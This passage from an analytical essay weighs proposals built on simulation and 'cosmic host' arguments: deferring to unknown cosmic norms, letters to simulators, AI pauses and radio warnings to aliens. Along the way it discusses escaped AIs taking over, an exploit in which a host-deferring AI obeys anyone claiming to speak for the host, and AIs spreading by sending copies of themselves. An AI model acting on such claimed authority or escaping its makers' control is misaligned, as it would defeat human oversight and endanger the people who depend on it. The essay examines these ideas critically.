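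Bostrom is less sure about when the host would want us to build superintelligence. To him, the clearest consideration is that most delays increase the chance that nobody ever builds it. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety mechanisms, and the pause ends once competitors catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban the running of advanced AI models, and the ban may outlast its six months as public attitudes harden and the agencies enforcing it gain influence. He expects the host to dislike the global ban more.

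He can't say whether the host would want us to solve alignment. If most of its members are AIs that escaped their makers' control, and such AIs usually end up with the same goal, they might welcome another escaped AI. If such AIs instead end up with competing goals that require unlimited resources, the host's members might prefer an AI with humanity's more modest goals.

### Deferring to norms that nobody can observe

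*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, identifies five successive assumptions in Bostrom's argument. Advanced civilisations have to be rational in some recognisable sense, and some of them have to coordinate over enormous distances. They need stable preferences about places they don't control, those preferences have to give us a reason to comply, and a superintelligence has to be able to discover them. If each assumption has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 17%.

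Some advanced civilisations might not want to influence anyone. They might hide from possible enemies, or leave young civilisations alone to preserve the variety of minds in the universe. They might sleep for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. Civilisations might also not have agreed on any norms yet, in which case humans would have nobody to defer to.

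The critique distinguishes norms from domination, in which a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it. By this definition, a simulator's wishes would not be norms for the people it simulates, because they can neither punish nor reward it. Those people would have a selfish reason to obey, but Bostrom's comparison with a polite guest would be much less apt.

Humility also gives little practical guidance to people who don't know what the norms are. A follow-up, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, includes discussions of Bostrom's paper by language models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced the objection that deferring to simulators and deferring to aliens would require entirely different rules. This seems right, since simulators control everything around us, while distant aliens may never affect us. Google's Gemini produced a warning about a "False God Exploit",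 in which an AI trained to defer to a cosmic host might obey anyone who convinced it that they spoke for the host.

The author also gave models 30 scenarios in which they had to choose between human welfare, reducing suffering and the host's preferences. Nearly all the models ranked the host last. With written instructions based on 90% confidence in a host, Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 35% of scenarios, up from 18%, but Claude Opus 4.6's share rose by only three percentage points. These results come from about three runs per model and are not evidence about whether a host exists, but they suggest that an AI would not become a cosmic citizen of this kind unless developers deliberately trained it to be one.

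If we are not simulated, we would lose little by building a cooperative AI with modest goals, and it would be useful if it met other superintelligences, but we could lose everything by building one that defers completely to a host. Bostrom points out that an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it decided that the host preferred this, which reassures the host but not the humans who depend on the AI. Almost any host would prefer a peaceful neighbour to an aggressive one, so there is little support for reversing his advice about cooperation. There is a stronger case for reversing his advice about timing, because a host that expected us to build an aggressive AI might want us to wait, or never to build one.

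### Appeals to the simulators

In July 2025, Miller and Turchin published a letter to the paperclip maximiser that they believe is simulating us. They ask it to keep the simulation running and to make humans as intelligent as it considers safe. They don't expect it to care about people, so they argue that we could be useful to it.

A mind that developed differently might notice mistakes that the simulator can't see in itself. For example, researchers made a superhuman Go program blunder by adding one or two meaningless stones to the board. Humans could also look for weaknesses in the simulator's plans, or give it practice in negotiating with other species. If the simulator might itself be simulated, treating us well could make a good impression on whoever is watching. Miller and Turchin also propose a trade like Matolcsi's, in which humans who kept control of their AI would make paperclips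 in exchange for good treatment.

If the simulator still decides to end the simulation, they ask it to first enhance human minds for long enough to write a better appeal, and then to make the end painless. They would also welcome a discreet sign that they are right, such as "a significant personal boost to our wealth, health, or cognition".

This works only if the simulator notices the letter, can act on it and has no better way of getting what it offers. A commenter asked whether a superintelligence clever enough to run such simulations could fail to think of these arguments itself. The reply was that the superintelligence runs trillions of simulations and ignores almost all the details, so a letter slightly improves the chance that it will consider the arguments. But a simulator that ignores the details of our world will probably ignore the letter too.

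Another commenter pointed out that any help would have to be too small to change history, or the simulator could no longer use the simulation to learn about the real world. The simulator could help only in places that scientists and journalists never examine, so making everyone more intelligent would ruin the experiment. The simulator could wait until the experiment was over, but by then it could copy a few useful people, or design a better critic, without running the other eight billion.

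The opposite advice is to avoid attracting the simulators' attention. Greene warned that simulators might end a simulation whose inhabitants discovered the truth. In *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), Scott Alexander replied that simulators would have to be monitoring us to notice such a discovery, and that we should expect them to monitor us anyway. If they do, they have already seen much speculation about simulations, and one more letter should make little difference in either direction.

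If we are not simulated, we lose almost nothing by writing the letter, and a similar letter could be useful. Miller and three co-authors had already written *An appeal to AI superintelligence* (2023), addressed to whatever superintelligence humanity builds. They invited readers to share copies so that the text would enter the training data of future AIs. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so this appeal has a much better chance of reaching its reader than the letter does.

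### Pausing AI to prolong the simulation

A commenter on *Our Reality* asked how we could keep the simulator interested, and suggested pausing AI for a limited time, because "the whole simulation will have to wait". The pause would have to be temporary, since *Our Reality* predicts that a permanent halt would also end the simulation.

A pause would gain us time only if the simulation runs until superintelligence appears, rather than until a fixed date. Bostrom notes that delaying superintelligence would make a simulation of the first kind use more resources, while one with a fixed end date might use fewer. If the simulator is waiting for superintelligence, each year of delay gives it more reason to end the simulation.

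Suppose that superintelligence would arrive in five years without a pause, that the simulation stops when it does, and that people are considering a ten-year pause. If the simulator has a 10% chance of ending the simulation in each year of the pause, people can expect about 7.6 more complete years with the pause, compared with 5 without it. If the annual chance is 20%, they can expect only about 4.1 with the pause. Nobody has any evidence about which probability is closer to the truth.

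The pause would also happen in the original history if people there decide as we do. With a million exact simulations of eight billion people, one extra year adds 8 × 10¹⁵ years of simulated life, or about 10¹⁴ lives of 80 years. That is 1% of the 10¹⁶ lives in the main example. If the pause changed the original history's chance of a long future by more than one percentage point, up or down, that change would matter more than the added simulated life. If the simulator has a fixed amount of computing power, running longer simulations means running fewer of them, so total simulated life might not increase.

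The case for a pause therefore depends mainly on its effects in the original history, and people disagree about those without mentioning simulations. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) emphasises that 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would lengthen the average life of people now alive, even with a 97% chance of killing everyone. When he allows for progress in safety research, Bostrom often favours moving quickly until the AI is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

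Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, so it gives no weight to the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent. He also leaves out simulations, which he considers relevant and important, because including them would obscure simpler points.

### Warning other civilisations

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, posted by Miller and Turchin in November 2025, proposes using existing radio transmitters to tell aliens that Earth may soon build a dangerous AI. The message would advise them not to run any program or build any machine from instructions sent from Earth until they had verified that no malicious AI was in control here.

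Most of the reasons given for warning aliens about AI don't involve simulations. An escaped AI could spread fastest by transmitting a copy of itself to civilisations careless enough to run it. If the warning prevented this, the AI would have to send ships. A ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light would reach the Andromeda galaxy about 280,000 years after the warning, which would give anyone there time to prepare. Slower expansion would also make a takeover less rewarding for the AI. The senders could also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well.

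Miller and Turchin add that simulators may prefer to keep running histories in which something interesting happens, such as contact with aliens. They also think an AI might postpone deciding what to do with humanity until it knew whether aliens had received the message. This would delay the result the simulators are waiting for.

These are weak reasons. No reply could arrive from Andromeda for five million years, so a simulator wouldn't have to simulate any aliens and would see only humans sending a signal. It might find this interesting, or it might find that simulating the delay takes a lot of computation. If the warning made an AI's behaviour more predictable, a simulator that concentrates on uncertain outcomes would have less reason to run our history again.

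If we are not simulated, the plan could cause several problems. Aliens might distrust Earth even after humanity had built a safe AI, and the proposal might make other work on AI safety look foolish. A commenter worried that the signal would give aliens the idea of building AI. Others feared that it would reveal our position to a hostile civilisation. Miller and Turchin answer that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone able to harm us probably knows about us already.

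Readers also doubted that anyone would receive the message. One asked what size of target a $50 million transmitter could reach in Andromeda, and how large the receiver would have to be. Turchin thought people who study interstellar messages had made such calculations, but didn't provide one. He assumed advanced civilisations would have enormous receivers, perhaps big enough to surround a star. Another reader replied that such civilisations would either have safe AI already or be AIs themselves, so they would have little use for the warning.

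In a discussion of the same proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, its defenders said that the warning was really aimed at our own AI. They compared sending it to being alone in a room with a would-be murderer called Jack and shouting his name out of the window. The person shouting doesn't know whether the police are outside, but Jack doesn't either, so he might be deterred. This argument works only if Jack thinks someone could hear. A superintelligence could work out how far the signal would carry, and would ignore a warning too weak for anyone to receive.

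### Simulators who listen and care

Lermen thinks there is a significant probability that we are simulated, but that the argument fails once people try to talk to the simulators or trade with them. For that to work, the simulators must be listening to what we say and be likely to change their minds because of it. He accuses people of defending the modest claim that we might be simulated and then relying on this much stronger one. He adds that if the simulators cared about our well-being and were willing to be kind, we would probably not be here.

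Even if we are probably simulated, the letter may be very unlikely to work. Suppose the chance that we are simulated is 98%, as in the main example. If there is a 10% chance that simulators pay attention to what people write, a 10% chance that they could then intervene without spoiling their experiment, and a 1% chance that an appeal would persuade them, the letter has about a one in 10,000 chance of working. Being certain that we are simulated would hardly change this.

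A one in 10,000 chance of saving everyone would justify an afternoon's writing if the letter could do no harm. But when the probabilities are this small, an appeal may be just as likely to make the simulators end the simulation sooner as to save us. Miller and Turchin partly answer Lermen's point about kindness by appealing to the simulator's interests, but this doesn't help if the simulator never reads the letter.

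His objection is less damaging to the other proposals. A pause could prolong a simulation even if its owner never reads what we write, as long as the simulation stops only when superintelligence appears. Bostrom's cooperative AI might benefit from good relations with aliens even if there are no simulators.

### Changing nothing

Robert Miles thinks he should follow much the same policy whether or not he is simulated, which is the natural alternative to all these proposals. Another commenter on *Our Reality* reached a similar conclusion, advising people to act as they would want to if their decisions really did influence huge amounts of resources. We can justify this approach without being confident that we are original, because we can foresee some of our effects on an original history but have almost no idea how simulators would respond to a letter, a pause or a radio signal.

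On this view, developers should still try to build an AI that cooperates and is content with limited resources, because it would be less dangerous if alignment partly failed. They don't need to train it to obey a host whose wishes nobody knows. Governments should pause AI if the pause would make it safer, but not to keep a simulation running. Appeals to our own future AI are also worth writing, since they take little effort and it may well read them.

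The broadcast to Andromeda isn't worth paying for until someone shows that a receiver there could detect it. Miller and Turchin's most useful idea is that civilisations should reward AIs for treating their makers well. They could promote it without a transmitter, because publishing it online would be enough to reach the AI whose behaviour they most want to change.
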